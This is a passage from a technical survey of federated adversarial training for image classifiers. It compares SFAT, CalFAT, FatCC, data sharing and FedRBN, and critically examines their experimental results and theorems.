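Zhu and colleagues recorded the distance between models during the CIFAR-10 experiments, with FedAvg and with FedProx's penalty. Readers can use these measurements to check whether less drift goes with more robustness.

| Method | Drift at round 10 | Drift at round 100 | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FAT with FedAvg | 11.56 | 23.49 | 32.56% |
| SFAT with FedAvg | 12.21 | 21.86 | 37.14% |
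| Plain FAT with FedProx | 4.71 | 12.61 | 33.83% |
| SFAT with FedProx | 5.89 | 10.81 | 36.64% |

FedProx nearly halved plain FAT's final drift and improved robust accuracy by 1.3 points. SFAT reduced the drift by only 7% but improved robust accuracy by 4.6 points. Adding FedProx to SFAT halved SFAT's drift, but robust accuracy fell slightly. A smaller distance between the models therefore cannot be the main reason SFAT improves robustness.

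Zhu and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say that SFAT targets the growth of drift over time, which they attribute to adversarial examples, rather than its overall level. Growth fits the results better than overall level does. Between rounds 10 and 100, drift grew by a factor of about 1.8 in both versions of SFAT, 2.0 in plain FAT with FedAvg and 2.7 in plain FAT with FedProx. But four runs are too few to establish the connection, and plain FAT with FedProx was more robust than plain FAT with FedAvg even though its drift grew faster.

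Reducing local training from ten epochs to one should also limit drift considerably, but it raised plain FAT's accuracy under PGD-20 only from 32.6% to 33.2%. On SVHN, increasing FedProx's penalty tenfold lowered plain FAT's robust accuracy by 1.3 points.

SFAT also works when there is little heterogeneity to correct. With IID data on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 37.4% to 42.8%, a larger gain than with non-IID data. AutoAttack accuracy rose by 2.2 points, and clean accuracy fell by 1.9. Zhu and colleagues suggest that clients overfit in different directions even with IID data. If so, much of SFAT's benefit may come from reducing overfitting, and its gains on non-IID data are weaker evidence that adversarial training increases the differences between clients.

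Still, the effect does seem specific to adversarial training. When they applied the same weights to ordinary federated training, clean accuracy fell.

### What the theorems assume

Zhu and colleagues support SFAT with two convergence theorems. One concerns centralised training on the slack objective. It requires the loss to be strongly concave in the input, so that the attacker faces a single smooth peak, which is not true of neural networks in general. Under this and other conditions, it bounds the average squared gradient after $T$ steps by a quantity that also applies to plain adversarial training, multiplied by

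$$1 + \alpha\, \frac{\bar\xi}{N}$$

where $\bar\xi$ is the average number of images held by the favoured clients minus the number held by the rest. With five equal clients and $\alpha = 1/11$, the factor is $1 - 0.6/11 = 0.945$. A smaller factor appears to mean faster convergence.

But 0.945 is also the sum of the weights in the slack objective before rescaling. The factor and the sum are always equal when the same clients' data enter both. Multiplying any objective by 0.945 shrinks its gradients without making it easier to minimise. In the server's average the weights add up to one, so the factor becomes one and the theorem gives SFAT no advantage.

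The other theorem covers federated training and assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the model's parameters. This assumption does not hold for neural networks, whose losses have many minima rather than one. Even with it, Zhu and colleagues describe the comparison with plain FAT as indefinite and identify only a possible case in which SFAT converges faster. The part of the bound that comes from clients moving apart during local training is $8(E-1)^2\varsigma^2$, where $E$ here counts local steps and $\varsigma^2$ limits the squared size of the gradients. This term does not depend on the weights, because the server chooses them only after the clients have drifted.

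Ding, An and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Smoothness Approximation Method Facilitate Generalization for Federated Adversarial Learning?*, studied the gap between performance on training data and on new data. They proved that the gradient on one client's data can differ from the overall gradient by at most

$$(2\rho L_z + 6L)\, D_i$$

where $\rho$ is the strength of the attack, $L_z$ and $L$ limit how quickly the loss and its gradient can change, and $D_i$ measures how far the distributions of original and altered data differ. Ding and colleagues take this to confirm that stronger attacks make clients more different. It shows that they could, since the bound grows with $\rho$, but the actual difference might stay far below it.

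For SFAT, their bounds on the gap divide the terms that depend on averaging by

$$r_\alpha = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{2\hat K}{K}$$

With one favoured client in five, $r_\alpha$ is 1.04 for $\alpha = 1/11$ and 1.08 for $\alpha = 1/6$, so the theory predicts an improvement of 4% to 7% in those terms. The predicted improvement keeps growing as $\alpha$ approaches one, but Zhu and colleagues found that values of $\alpha$ above 1/6 could harm clean accuracy.

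Ding and colleagues tested these ideas on SVHN, mostly with 40 clients. The gap between training and test accuracy grew with stronger attacks and with more skew. With a suitable $\alpha$, the gap was smaller for SFAT than for plain FAT, which is consistent with SFAT reducing overfitting. However, a small gap does not imply high robustness, because a model that does badly on its training data can also have one.

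They also propose, but do not test, a different averaging rule that would weight each client by how far its altered images differ from its originals. This would favour the clients that the attack affects most, which is nearly the reverse of SFAT's weighting.

Later work has not adopted either FedDynAT or SFAT as the standard. In August 2026, Xiong and colleagues still called plain FAT the state of the art against adversarial examples. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* compares its data-sharing method with CalFAT. The paper reports 50.2% robust accuracy after 150 rounds on CIFAR-10 with five clients and strong label skew.

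### Who loses when hard clients count less

A client's adversarial loss may be high because its model has drifted or because its images are hard to classify. SFAT's weighting doesn't distinguish between these causes, so it might give less weight in every round to a hospital with an old scanner, or to a client with many images of cats and dogs, which are easily confused. Under label skew, the shared model would then learn less about the classes that such a client holds, which would affect other clients too.

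Agnostic federated learning, which Mehryar Mohri and colleagues proposed in 2019, has the opposite preference. It minimises the loss under the worst possible choice of client weights:

$$\min_\theta\, \max_{\lambda}\, \sum_{k} \lambda_k F_k(\theta)$$

The weights $\lambda_k$ add up to one. If they can otherwise take any values, all of the weight goes to the client with the highest loss $F_k$. The aim is a model that serves every client acceptably.

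Zhu and colleagues argue that this approach is wrong for adversarial training. They tested a reversed SFAT, in which the lowest-loss client counts for less than the others. The table shows the results with five clients, where a multiplier of 1 is plain FAT.

| Multiplier for the lowest-loss client | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, CW | SVHN, clean | SVHN, CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 63.44% | 33.99% | 90.60% | 70.51% |
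| 1.2 | 62.26% | 33.31% | 91.25% | 69.79% |
| 1 | 57.45% | 30.52% | 91.24% | 67.89% |
| 0.8 | 50.45% | 26.62% | 90.03% | 64.32% |
| 0.6 | 40.47% | 23.19% | 89.46% | 58.96% |

The trend is strong and consistent. A multiplier of 0.6 reduces the lowest-loss client's weight from 0.2 to 0.13, which lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 17 points. Such a large drop from so small a shift is surprising, and the theorems do not explain it.

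This experiment does not test agnostic federated learning itself, although Zhu and colleagues present it as evidence against that method. Reversed SFAT takes weight from the best client and spreads it evenly over the other four, without searching for the worst-served client. The results give the shared model's accuracy on a common test set. Agnostic federated learning accepts a lower average to improve results for the worst client, so judging it requires results for each client.

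On SVHN, where part of each client's data was held back for testing, robust accuracy rose for all five clients under SFAT. The client with the lowest accuracy improved from 62.0% to 63.5%, while one of the others gained almost nothing. For CIFAR-10, per-client figures are available only for training data. Clients with higher accuracy to begin with tended to gain more, with one rising from 66.0% to 66.6% and another from 80.4% to 83.2%.

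Zhu and colleagues also observed that the favoured client changed from round to round, and that each of the five clients was favoured about equally often. They conclude that no client is persistently neglected. This is hard to reconcile with plain FAT's robust training accuracy on CIFAR-10, which ranged from 59% to 80% across clients, because a client at 59% should seldom have the lowest loss. The two observations may come from different runs.

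Five clients with equal amounts of data are also an easy case. In the CelebA experiment, the server used $\alpha = 1/6$ and favoured two-fifths of the 455 clients. If the clients had equal amounts of data, one that was never favoured would count about 14% less than under FedAvg. Lasting neglect would be most likely to appear in this experiment, but the paper gives only average accuracy for it.

*Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Client Drift Minimization* (Krouka, Ben Issaid and Bennis, 2025) combines training for the worst-served client with a separate penalty that limits drift and adapts during local training. The convergence proof assumes a convex loss, as the federated theorem for SFAT does, but allows some clients to miss rounds. The method addresses unequal performance across clients in ordinary federated learning, not adversarial examples. No one has yet tested whether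 its penalty could prevent the damage that reversed weights did to adversarial training.

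## Different class proportions and how to correct for them

FedDynAT and SFAT try to limit client drift whatever its cause. Label skew has a more specific effect, which each client can correct in its own training. If cats are common on one client and rare on another, the two clients' models should assign different probabilities to "cat" for the same blurry photograph. Training therefore makes the models diverge even if cats look the same on both clients.

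### Why class proportions change the classifier

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each class $y$ given an image $x$. By Bayes' rule, this probability on client $i$ is

$$p_i(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\, p_i(y)}{\sum_l p(x \mid l)\, p_i(l)}$$

Only the class frequencies $p_i(y)$ on the right-hand side depend on the client, because under *CalFAT*'s definition of label skew, every client has the same distribution of images within each class. Suppose a blurry photograph is as likely to occur among cats as among dogs. It then shows a cat with probability 0.9 on a client with 90% cats and 10% dogs, but with probability 0.1 on a client with the opposite proportions. Both probabilities are correct for their own client's data, but a single shared model can't output both for the same photograph.

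Class frequencies matter most for ambiguous images. If no cat ever looked like a dog, a classifier could tell them apart from the image alone. Adversarial training probably makes the frequencies matter more, because an altered image gives weaker evidence of its class.

The effect also appears in the gradients. Xiong and colleagues write a client's gradient as a sum over classes, with each class weighted by its share of the client's images. On the first client, cats therefore get nine times the weight of dogs.

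Measurements from ordinary federated training fit this explanation. *No Fear of Heterogeneity* (2021) compared the clients' models layer by layer under strong label skew (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1). The final layer, which turns features into class scores, differed most between clients. One would expect this, because a change in class frequencies shifts each class's score by a constant.

### CalFAT's two propositions

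CalFAT's theory measures how far apart the models of $m$ clients are by the sample variance of their parameters:

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big\|\theta_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\theta_j\Big\|^2$$

In the first proposition, clients fit $p_i(y \mid x)$ directly, as in plain FAT. As their datasets grow, $s^2$ approaches a constant greater than zero, so more data would not make the models agree. In the second proposition, each client fits only the shared part, $p(x \mid y)$, and supplies its own class frequencies separately. All clients then estimate the same distribution, and $s^2$ approaches zero.

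Both proofs assume that a single set of parameters fits the data best, but a neural network computes the same function after two of its neurons swap places. The proofs also require plenty of images of every class, whereas some clients in CalFAT's main experiments have none of some classes. Each client also alters its images against its own model, so the altered ships may differ between clients even if the original ships do not. The propositions explain the idea behind the method, but they do not guarantee that it makes real models agree.

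### The calibrated loss

A classifier gives each class a raw score, or logit, $f^y(x)$, and converts the logits into probabilities. CalFAT treats $\exp(f^y(x))$ as the model's estimate of $p(x \mid y)$, up to a factor that is the same for every class. Client $i$ estimates its class frequencies by counting its labels:

$$\pi_i^y = \frac{n_i^y}{n_i} + \delta$$

Here $n_i^y$ is the number of its images in class $y$, and the small constant $\delta$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Substituting both estimates into Bayes' rule gives

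$$p_i(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f^y(x))\,\pi_i^y}{\sum_l \exp(f^l(x))\,\pi_i^l} = \frac{\exp(f^y(x) + \log \pi_i^y)}{\sum_l \exp(f^l(x) + \log \pi_i^l)}$$

To correct for different class proportions, the client adds the log of each class's frequency to that class's logit. The training loss is the negative log of the resulting probability for the correct label, computed on an adversarial example.

Suppose a client's data is 90% class A and 10% class B, and the model gives an image logits of 1 for A and 2 for B. Without calibration, the probability of B is $e^2/(e^1 + e^2) = 0.73$, and if B is correct, the loss is 0.31. Calibration adds $\log 0.9 = -0.11$ to the first logit and $\log 0.1 = -2.30$ to the second, so the probability of B falls to 0.23 and the loss rises to 1.46. To get back to 0.73, the model would have to raise its own logit for B by 2.2. Calibration thus lowers the rare class's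 probability during training, which forces the model to give that class a higher logit.

The same logits also work for a client with 10% A and 90% B, where calibration raises the probability of B to 0.96. One model can fit both clients because the added terms account for the class frequencies.

After training, the model predicts from its logits without the added terms, which amounts to assuming that all classes are equally common. This suits CIFAR-10, whose test set has 1,000 images per class. In a clinic where 1% of patients have a disease, the model would diagnose it too often unless the clinic added the log of each class's real frequency to the logits.

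In CalFAT, each client counts its own labels and sends only its model parameters. Some corrections for ordinary federated learning work the same way. *FedCC* (2026) lists several that rescale or calibrate class scores, including the method from *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022). *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) instead weights each client's loss towards a common class mix, and clients may have to tell the server their class frequencies to set that target.

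### Hospitals with different scanners

Calibration depends on each class's images being alike everywhere, which may not hold for hospitals with different scanners. Suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals have a disease, and a bright patch appears on 80% of diseased patients' scans. Among healthy patients, the patch appears on 10% of scans from the first hospital's new scanner and 40% from the second hospital's old one. The probability of disease given a patch is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89 at the first hospital and 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67 at the second.

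The hospitals need different classifiers even though their class frequencies are the same. Calibration adds $\log 0.5$ to both logits at both hospitals, which changes nothing. If the frequencies differed too, calibration would correct only for that difference.

This is feature skew, which *CalFAT* leaves to future work. *Domain-Skewed Federated Learning with Feature Decoupling and Calibration* gives the example of a client that learns to recognise a "sketch giraffe" rather than a giraffe. *FedDAG* (2026) tested feature and label skew together in ordinary federated training by combining Dirichlet class mixes with different image corruptions. *CalFAT*'s experiments have only label skew, the condition that suits its method best.

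### A matching loss for the attack

CalFAT also changes how clients make adversarial examples. In plain FAT, PGD looks for the altered image that makes the correct label least likely. In CalFAT, it looks for the altered image $x'$ whose predicted probabilities differ most from those of the original. It maximises

$$-\sum_y q_i^y(x)\, \log q_i^y(x')$$

where $q_i^y$ is the calibrated probability of class $y$ on client $i$. This has the same maximum as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, because the two quantities differ by an amount that does not depend on $x'$. TRADES also compares predictions in this way, but makes the comparison part of the training loss. CalFAT uses it only to find the altered images and then trains on them with the calibrated loss.

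The attack uses the client's class frequencies, so two clients with identical models can alter the same image differently. If a client has hardly any ship images, raising the score for "ship" barely changes the calibrated prediction. The attack will therefore tend to make the model confuse the client's common classes with each other, although someone attacking the finished model could aim for any class.

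### Large gains in clean accuracy, small gains under AutoAttack

The main experiments used five clients, a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and a small convolutional network. In each of 150 rounds, every client made one pass over its data. The table gives averages over five runs on CIFAR-10. In "mixed training", the method of Zizzo and colleagues, clients alter only some of their images. GAIRAT gives more weight to images near the decision boundary, and FedRBN was designed to spread robustness to clients with few resources.

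| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FAT | 46.96% | 26.74% | 24.38% | 22.47% |
| Mixed training | 53.35% | 26.27% | 22.79% | 21.89% |
| TRADES | 46.06% | 26.31% | 22.86% | 21.70% |
| GAIRAT | 48.42% | 27.20% | 22.78% | 21.96% |
| FedRBN | 47.80% | 26.30% | 22.00% | 21.33% |
| CalFAT | 64.69% | 31.12% | 24.69% | 22.91% |

Compared with plain FAT, CalFAT raised clean accuracy by 17.7 points and accuracy under PGD-20 by 4.4, but accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.4. The result under CW is similar to that under AutoAttack, so the PGD-20 result probably overstates the gain in robustness.

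The other datasets show the same pattern. CalFAT's clean accuracy was higher than that of the best competing method by 9.7 points on CIFAR-100, 25.7 on SVHN and 15.6 on a 12-class subset of ImageNet. Under AutoAttack, its lead over the best competing method was less than one point on all three.

Results with IID data show how much of the damage from label skew CalFAT repaired on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean, IID | Clean, skewed | PGD-20, IID | PGD-20, skewed |
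|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FAT | 75.89% | 46.96% | 42.16% | 26.74% |
| CalFAT | 74.23% | 64.69% | 44.68% | 31.12% |

Skew lowered clean accuracy by 28.9 points for plain FAT but only 9.5 for CalFAT. Under PGD-20, it lowered accuracy by 15.4 points for plain FAT and 13.6 for CalFAT. CalFAT therefore avoided two-thirds of the loss of clean accuracy but only about an eighth of the loss of robustness. Different class frequencies seem to explain much of the first loss but little of the second. A likely reason is that calibration can stop training from neglecting a client's few ship images, but it can't supply the additional images needed to learn what altered ships look like.

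A test of individual clients gives the most direct evidence that calibration works as intended. Each client started from the same well-trained model and trained it for one epoch on its own data. With GAIRAT, one client's model was 93% accurate on cars, 81% on cats, 74% on frogs and 0% on the other seven classes. With CalFAT, the same client's model had a lowest class accuracy of 17%, on deer. Averaged over all classes and clients, clean accuracy was about 21% with GAIRAT and 59% with CalFAT.

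All the methods became less accurate with more clients, but CalFAT remained the most accurate. With 100 clients, CalFAT reached 40.7% clean accuracy and 12.5% under AutoAttack, compared with 23.9% and 10.8% for plain FAT. A larger network increased the apparent gain in robustness. With ResNet-18 and five clients, accuracy under PGD-20 was 47.9% for CalFAT and 30.0% for plain FAT, but *CalFAT* gives no AutoAttack results for this network.

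### Which part of CalFAT matters

The calibrated loss accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Adding it to plain FAT, without the new attack, raised clean accuracy from 46.96% to 63.91% and accuracy under PGD-20 from 26.74% to 30.72%. It also improved mixed training and TRADES.

Logit adjustment, an older method for centralised training with rare classes, raised plain FAT only to 59.79% and 28.84%. This is puzzling because its loss has the same form as CalFAT's when its scaling parameter is one. The difference in results presumably comes from how the experimenters set up logit adjustment.

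The matching loss contributes less. The table gives results at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05, where the skew is even stronger.

| Version | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CalFAT | 61.03% | 29.49% | 20.35% |
| Without the matching loss | 60.05% | 27.59% | 19.79% |
| Without the calibrated loss | 52.59% | 20.55% | 16.37% |

Without the calibrated loss, the model was less robust than plain FAT, which reached 25.03% under PGD-20 at this level of skew. This may be because the attack used calibrated predictions but the training loss did not. But with IID data, where calibration has no effect, CalFAT beat plain FAT by 2.5 points under PGD-20. The only remaining difference there is the matching loss, so the matching loss seems to help when the attack and training loss are consistent.

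Clients also need to alter most of their images. On SVHN, accuracy under PGD-20 was 1.3% when they altered none, 32.4% when they altered 30% and 41.6% when they altered all of them.

The AutoAttack figures for full CalFAT are inconsistent. At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05, the ablation gives 20.35% and a comparison with other methods gives 25.66%, although clean and PGD-20 accuracy are almost identical in the two. The results also differ by more than three points at 0.2 and 0.3. The lower figures are more plausible because they fall steadily as the skew increases and fit the 22.91% from the main experiment. The higher figure at 0.05 also exceeds the 23.55% measured under CW, which is usually a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

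In a later comparison by Hossain and colleagues, the figures for plain FAT, TRADES and CalFAT match those in *CalFAT* to the first decimal place, including the doubtful 25.7%. They therefore probably compared their method, FAML, with the published figures rather than rerunning the earlier methods, and its lead over CalFAT under AutoAttack may be larger than it appears.

### Logit calibration with feature contrast

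Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Logit Calibration and Feature Contrast for Robust Federated Learning on Non-IID Data*, object that CalFAT's use of class frequencies may breach clients' privacy. The objection seems mistaken, since the frequencies stay on the client. Their own method, FatCC, counts the labels in each batch and multiplies the logits instead of adding to them. If class $j$ makes up a share $p_j$ of the batch, its logit is multiplied by

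$$w_j = a\,(1 - p_j)^b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are adjustable. The aim is to give rare classes more weight, but the formula can have the opposite effect to CalFAT's. In the example with 90% A, 10% B and logits 1 and 2, setting $a = 1$ and $b = 2$ gives weights of 0.01 and 0.81. The logits become 0.01 and 1.62, so the probability of B rises from 0.73 to 0.83 and the loss on a B image falls from 0.31 to 0.18. The model then has less reason to raise its score for B.

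The second part of FatCC, feature contrast, uses shared class averages like those in FedBAT. If $g_j$ is the shared feature vector for class $j$, then for an altered image with features $h$ and label $y$, the added loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(h, g_y)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(h, g_j)/\tau)}$$

where the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and $\tau = 0.07$. FedBAT only pulls an image's features towards the vector for its own class, while this loss also pushes them away from the others.

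Clients send class averages instead of images. On CIFAR-10, these are ten vectors of 512 numbers. Qiao and colleagues consider them privacy-friendly because they are averaged twice, first over a client's images and then over the clients. But the server receives each client's averages before the second averaging.

The main experiments used five clients, a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 10% of the MNIST training images. FedALC is an earlier calibration method from *Towards Robust Federated Learning via Logits Calibration on Non-IID Data* (Qiao, Adhikary and colleagues, 2024). Each cell shows clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy.

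| Training | CIFAR-10, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | MNIST, non-IID | MNIST, IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no defence | 41.6 / 0.6 | 48.7 / 0.4 | 91.4 / 0.0 | 85.7 / 0.0 |
| Plain FAT | 23.9 / 17.7 | 27.3 / 16.3 | 73.0 / 4.4 | 60.2 / 6.1 |
| FedALC | 38.6 / 20.1 | 36.6 / 20.2 | 95.1 / 8.0 | 94.5 / 7.3 |
| FatCC | 43.1 / 20.8 | 45.5 / 20.5 | 96.7 / 23.4 | 96.6 / 27.1 |

FatCC outperformed the other defences throughout, but probably not because it corrects for label skew. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 19.2 points higher than plain FAT's with non-IID data and 18.2 points higher with IID data, where there was almost no skew to correct.

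Faster learning is a more likely explanation. Plain FAT reached only 60% on IID MNIST, a very easy dataset, so its training was probably far from finished. For CIFAR-10, FatCC used $a = 10$ and $b = 5$. When all ten classes are equally common, these values multiply every logit by 5.9, which enlarges the gradients much as a higher learning rate would. In a test with all the MNIST training images, FatCC led plain FAT by only about two points in clean accuracy, but still by about 20 points under a 40-step PGD attack.

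Removing either part of the method lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 43.1% to 33.7% without logit calibration and to 35.4% without feature contrast. The experiments did not include CalFAT, so they do not show which form of calibration is better.

### Sharing images instead

Researchers can also change the class proportions directly by giving clients shared data. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* sets aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images per class as a common pool and gives every client a random part of it. For example, if each of ten clients holds 4,000 images of a single class, giving each client half of the pool adds 500 images of every class. The client's original class then falls from 100% of its data to 50%. Unlike CalFAT and FatCC, this method needs images that clients are willing to share or a suitable public dataset.

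A small pool was enough for most of the benefit. With five clients that each held two classes, the results were as follows.

| Share of the pool given to each client | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.7% | 24.5% |
| 10% | 62.4% | 50.9% |
| 40% | 70.1% | 54.8% |
| 100% | 73.8% | 56.2% |

The first 10% is only 100 images per class, so the sharp rise comes from the missing classes rather than the amount of data.

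The robust accuracies are less trustworthy because FGSM is a weak attack and the experimenters added random noise to the test images, as Dang and colleagues had done in 2023. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, more than three times the attack's limit of 0.031. In one test without shared images, accuracy was again higher under PGD attack (59%) than on unaltered images (57.8%).

The same problem affects the study's comparison of activation functions, which a network applies to each neuron's output. The experimenters trained a central model with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and with ten alternatives. ReLU gave the highest FGSM accuracy, 68.0%, when the learning rate was fixed. When the learning rate fell during training, ReLU reached only 50.7%, and Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, was highest at 58.9%. The ranking depends on the learning rate schedule. All of the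 federated experiments used ReLU, so they do not show whether another function would work better under label skew.

*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* also concludes that sharing data works better than CalFAT. At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, it reports clean accuracy of 68.5% for data sharing and 64.7% for CalFAT. It reports FGSM accuracy of 35.0% for CalFAT and, for data sharing, 50.2% in one passage and 54.7% in another. But the CalFAT figures come from the small convolutional network, while the data-sharing model was a modified ResNet-18. With an ordinary ResNet-18, CalFAT had reached 76.7% clean accuracy and 47.9% under PGD-20, a stronger attack than FGSM, without shared images or added noise. A fair comparison might well favour CalFAT.

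## Clients with limited computing power

CalFAT and most of the other methods so far change the client's loss or the server's averaging, but the clients still run PGD on every batch. With $T$ PGD steps, this multiplies the client's work by about $T + 1$, because each step needs a forward and backward pass.

*Federated Robustness Propagation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives operation counts for clients that used seven PGD steps. The counts imply that adversarial training required eight times as much computation from a client as ordinary training. At that ratio, a phone that needs ten minutes for ordinary local training would need 80 for adversarial training, and the server can't finish the round until the phone is done.

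### Computation, memory and communication

The PGD steps multiply computation but hardly raise peak memory, because they run one after another and each can reuse the memory of the step before. Memory becomes a problem because robust models tend to need large networks. *FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested plain FAT on a small convolutional network and on one that needs five times as much memory. On CIFAR-10, the larger network raised clean accuracy from 66.6% to 79.7% and accuracy under PGD-20 from 54.3% to 56.8%. On Caltech-256, which has larger photographs in 256 classes, it raised clean accuracy from 25.6% to 46.6% and accuracy under PGD-20 from 13.5% to 19.8%.

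The images that PGD alters stay on the client, so they add no communication. Traffic depends on the number of parameters and the number of rounds, and adversarial training can increase both. One of Shah and colleagues' networks needed 800 rounds instead of 300.

Methods that reduce communication may not reduce memory use. *Warming Up for Zeroth-Order Federated Pre-Training with Low Resource Clients* (2025) points out that a client that compresses its updates still needs the full memory for a backward pass. Zeroth-order methods avoid that pass by estimating gradients from changes in the loss. An adversarial version would also have to replace the backward passes that PGD uses to generate adversarial examples.

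### One attack step instead of ten

The simplest way to save computation is to take fewer attack steps, as in *SAFE*. With FGSM, a client makes two passes per batch, compared with eleven for ten-step PGD.

Training with FGSM risks an abrupt failure known as catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD can quickly fall almost to zero while accuracy under FGSM stays high. This happens when the loss comes to peak partway to the limit $\varepsilon$. FGSM's single full-length step jumps over the peak, while PGD's shorter steps still find it. Starting FGSM from a random point reduces the risk, but clients should still test the model with PGD from time to time, or they will not notice the failure.

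"Free" adversarial training also reduces computation, by using each backward pass to update both the altered images and the model. An epoch therefore takes about as much computation as in ordinary training.

### FedRBN: robustness from other clients

In Hong and colleagues' method, FedRBN, only clients with enough computing power train adversarially. The others train on unaltered images and gain robustness through the network's batch-normalisation layers.

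A batch-normalisation layer rescales each internal value $x$ of the network:

$$\text{BN}(x) = w\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon_0}} + b$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the value's mean and variance over the data, $w$ and $b$ are trainable parameters, and the small constant $\epsilon_0$ prevents division by zero. Adversarial changes are almost invisible in an image but shift these internal values noticeably. Suppose a value has mean 2 and variance 1 on unaltered images and mean 3 on altered ones. Normalizing with the statistics for unaltered images then gives about 1 instead of 0 for a typical altered image, so the later layers receive inputs they are not adapted to.

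FedRBN therefore gives each client two sets of statistics, a clean set $(\mu, \sigma^2)$ and an adversarial set $(\mu_a, \sigma_a^2)$. Both sets are specific to the client, because images from different sources also have different statistics. The server averages only the remaining parameters, so each client ends up with a slightly different model. A round works as follows.

1. A client that can afford adversarial training runs PGD. It passes unaltered images through the network with the clean set and altered images with the adversarial set, and gives the two losses equal weight.
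2. Every other client trains on unaltered images, which gives it a clean set but no adversarial one.
3. The clients send their parameters and statistics to the server. (The statistics are a tiny addition to the upload, but they describe private images.)
4. The server averages the parameters and estimates the missing adversarial sets from those of the clients that have one.

For a client $k$ without an adversarial set, the estimated mean is a weighted average over the set $S$ of clients that train adversarially, and the variance follows the same rule:

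$$\hat\mu_{a,k} = \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_j\, \mu_{a,j}$$

(The published formula also divides by the number of clients in $S$. This is probably a slip, since the weights already add up to one.)

The weights favour clients with similar data. The server can't see the data, so it compares the clean statistics, which every client has. In each layer $l$, it averages the cosine similarity of the means and that of the variances, and then it averages over the $L$ layers:

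$$s_j = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\cos(\mu_k^l, \mu_j^l) + \cos(\sigma_k^{2,l}, \sigma_j^{2,l})}{2}, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(s_j/0.01)}{\sum_{i \in S}\exp(s_i/0.01)}$$

Dividing by 0.01 makes small differences count. If two clients have similarities of 0.95 and 0.93, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

Borrowed statistics may not fit the rest of the network. In the next round, client $k$ therefore holds them fixed and passes each unaltered image through the network twice, once with each set. Its loss is

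$$(1 - \lambda)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x; \text{BN}_c), y\big) + \lambda\,\text{CE}\big(f(x; \text{BN}_a), y\big)$$

where $\text{BN}_c$ is the clean set, $\text{BN}_a$ the borrowed adversarial set, and $\lambda$ usually 0.5. The second term is the calibration loss. It adapts the other parameters to the borrowed statistics without any attack. The second pass doubles the client's work, which is still only a quarter of the cost of seven-step adversarial training.

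### How far the robustness spreads

The main experiment used 50 clients, ten for each of five collections of digits, including MNIST and house numbers. Another used 30 clients and DomainNet, which has larger images in six styles, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. Both experiments have feature skew, while most others have label skew. The attack was seven-step PGD with $\varepsilon$ = 8/255. In the last two rows of the table, only the clients with MNIST digits or DomainNet's photographs trained adversarially. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

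| Clients that train adversarially | Digits | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| All | 84.9 / 62.0 | 61.6 / 35.7 |
| 20%, no calibration loss | 83.5 / 51.0 | 62.5 / 21.4 |
| 20%, with calibration loss | 87.3 / 55.8 | 62.5 / 28.1 |
| One collection or style, no calibration loss | 80.2 / 41.5 | 56.1 / 12.8 |
| One collection or style, with calibration loss | 86.5 / 58.5 | 63.9 / 26.4 |

FedRBN reached 62.0% robust accuracy on digits when all clients trained adversarially. When only 20% of them did, its accuracy was about six points lower, and it needed 39% as much computation. Ordinary federated averaging, with the same share of clients training adversarially, reached only about 43%.

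The calibration loss contributed much more than the similarity weights. It added 4.8 points on digits, whereas using similarity weights instead of equal weights added 0.4.

For about the same total computation, FedRBN reached 86.2% clean and 56.1% robust accuracy on digits, while free adversarial training on every client with FedAvg reached 63.6% and 47.1%. FedRBN was also more accurate than plain averaging under AutoAttack, at 48.3% against 32.9%.

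The method needs a client with similar data to train adversarially. Hong and colleagues prove a bound on a client's adversarial error that grows with the distance between its data and those of the clients it borrows from. No choice of weights can bring that distance below the distance to the most similar client. Without the calibration loss, robust accuracy on digits fell from 51.0% to 41.5% when all the adversarial training took place on MNIST.

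On digits, the calibration loss appears to remove this limit, but the 58.5% result behind this is doubtful. It is higher than the result with adversarial training on 20% of all clients, but it was obtained with similarity weights, and equal weights gave only 51.5%. A difference of seven points makes little sense, because the weights can only distinguish between ten clients with MNIST digits, whose statistics should be nearly the same. On DomainNet, both kinds of weights gave 26.4%.

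Server-side methods do not require any client to train adversarially. In *DART* (2025), all clients train on unaltered images and do no extra work. The server, which has far more computing power, trains the combined model for robustness without using their data. TrajSyn, which builds a synthetic dataset on the server, divides the work the same way.

### FedProphet: training a large model in parts

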